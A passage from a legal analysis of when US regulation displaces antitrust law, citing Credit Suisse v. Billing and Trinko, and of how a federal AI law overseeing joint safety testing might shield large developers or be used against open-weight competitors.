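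The forum cannot fine a company or overrule a member, and each regulator keeps its own powers and duties. So a company can still receive two sets of demands about the same model, as xAI might after the separate British investigations into Grok.

### When regulation displaces antitrust in the United States

EU competition law rarely gives way to regulation. American courts are more willing to let regulation take the place of antitrust law.

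In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of colluding over the sale of newly listed shares. The Supreme Court assumed that the banks' conduct was unlawful under securities rules, but still dismissed the antitrust case because it was "clearly incompatible" with securities law. The Court considered four points: whether a regulator had authority over the conduct, whether it used that authority, whether the two laws might impose conflicting requirements, and whether the conduct was central to what the regulator supervised.

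Regulation can weaken an antitrust claim even when antitrust law still applies. In *Trinko*, which concerned a monopolist's freedom to choose whom it deals with, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its network and expressly preserved antitrust law. But the Supreme Court refused to create a new antitrust duty to share, reasoning that antitrust intervention would add little where a regulator was already dealing with the problem. The EU court drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Slovak Telekom*, where a similar regulatory duty made the competition case easier.

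A future federal AI law could therefore limit antitrust claims even without an express exemption like the one some senators sought in the defence bill. Suppose Congress gave an agency power to supervise joint safety tests and decide when developers may release their most capable models. If the agency actively used that power, developers facing a suit like *Buist* could argue that an antitrust court might punish them for coordination the agency wanted. Their argument would be much weaker if the law only required them to publish safety reports, because antitrust law would not conflict with that duty.

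The same protection could hurt smaller developers. If large companies used an agency's testing process to keep out an open-weight competitor, they might claim that the agency's supervision barred the competitor's antitrust suit. Congress could avoid this by preserving antitrust law in general and exempting only specified cooperation. Even then, courts might be reluctant under *Trinko* to order a dominant developer to share its models or computing power, so Congress would have to write any such duty into the AI law.
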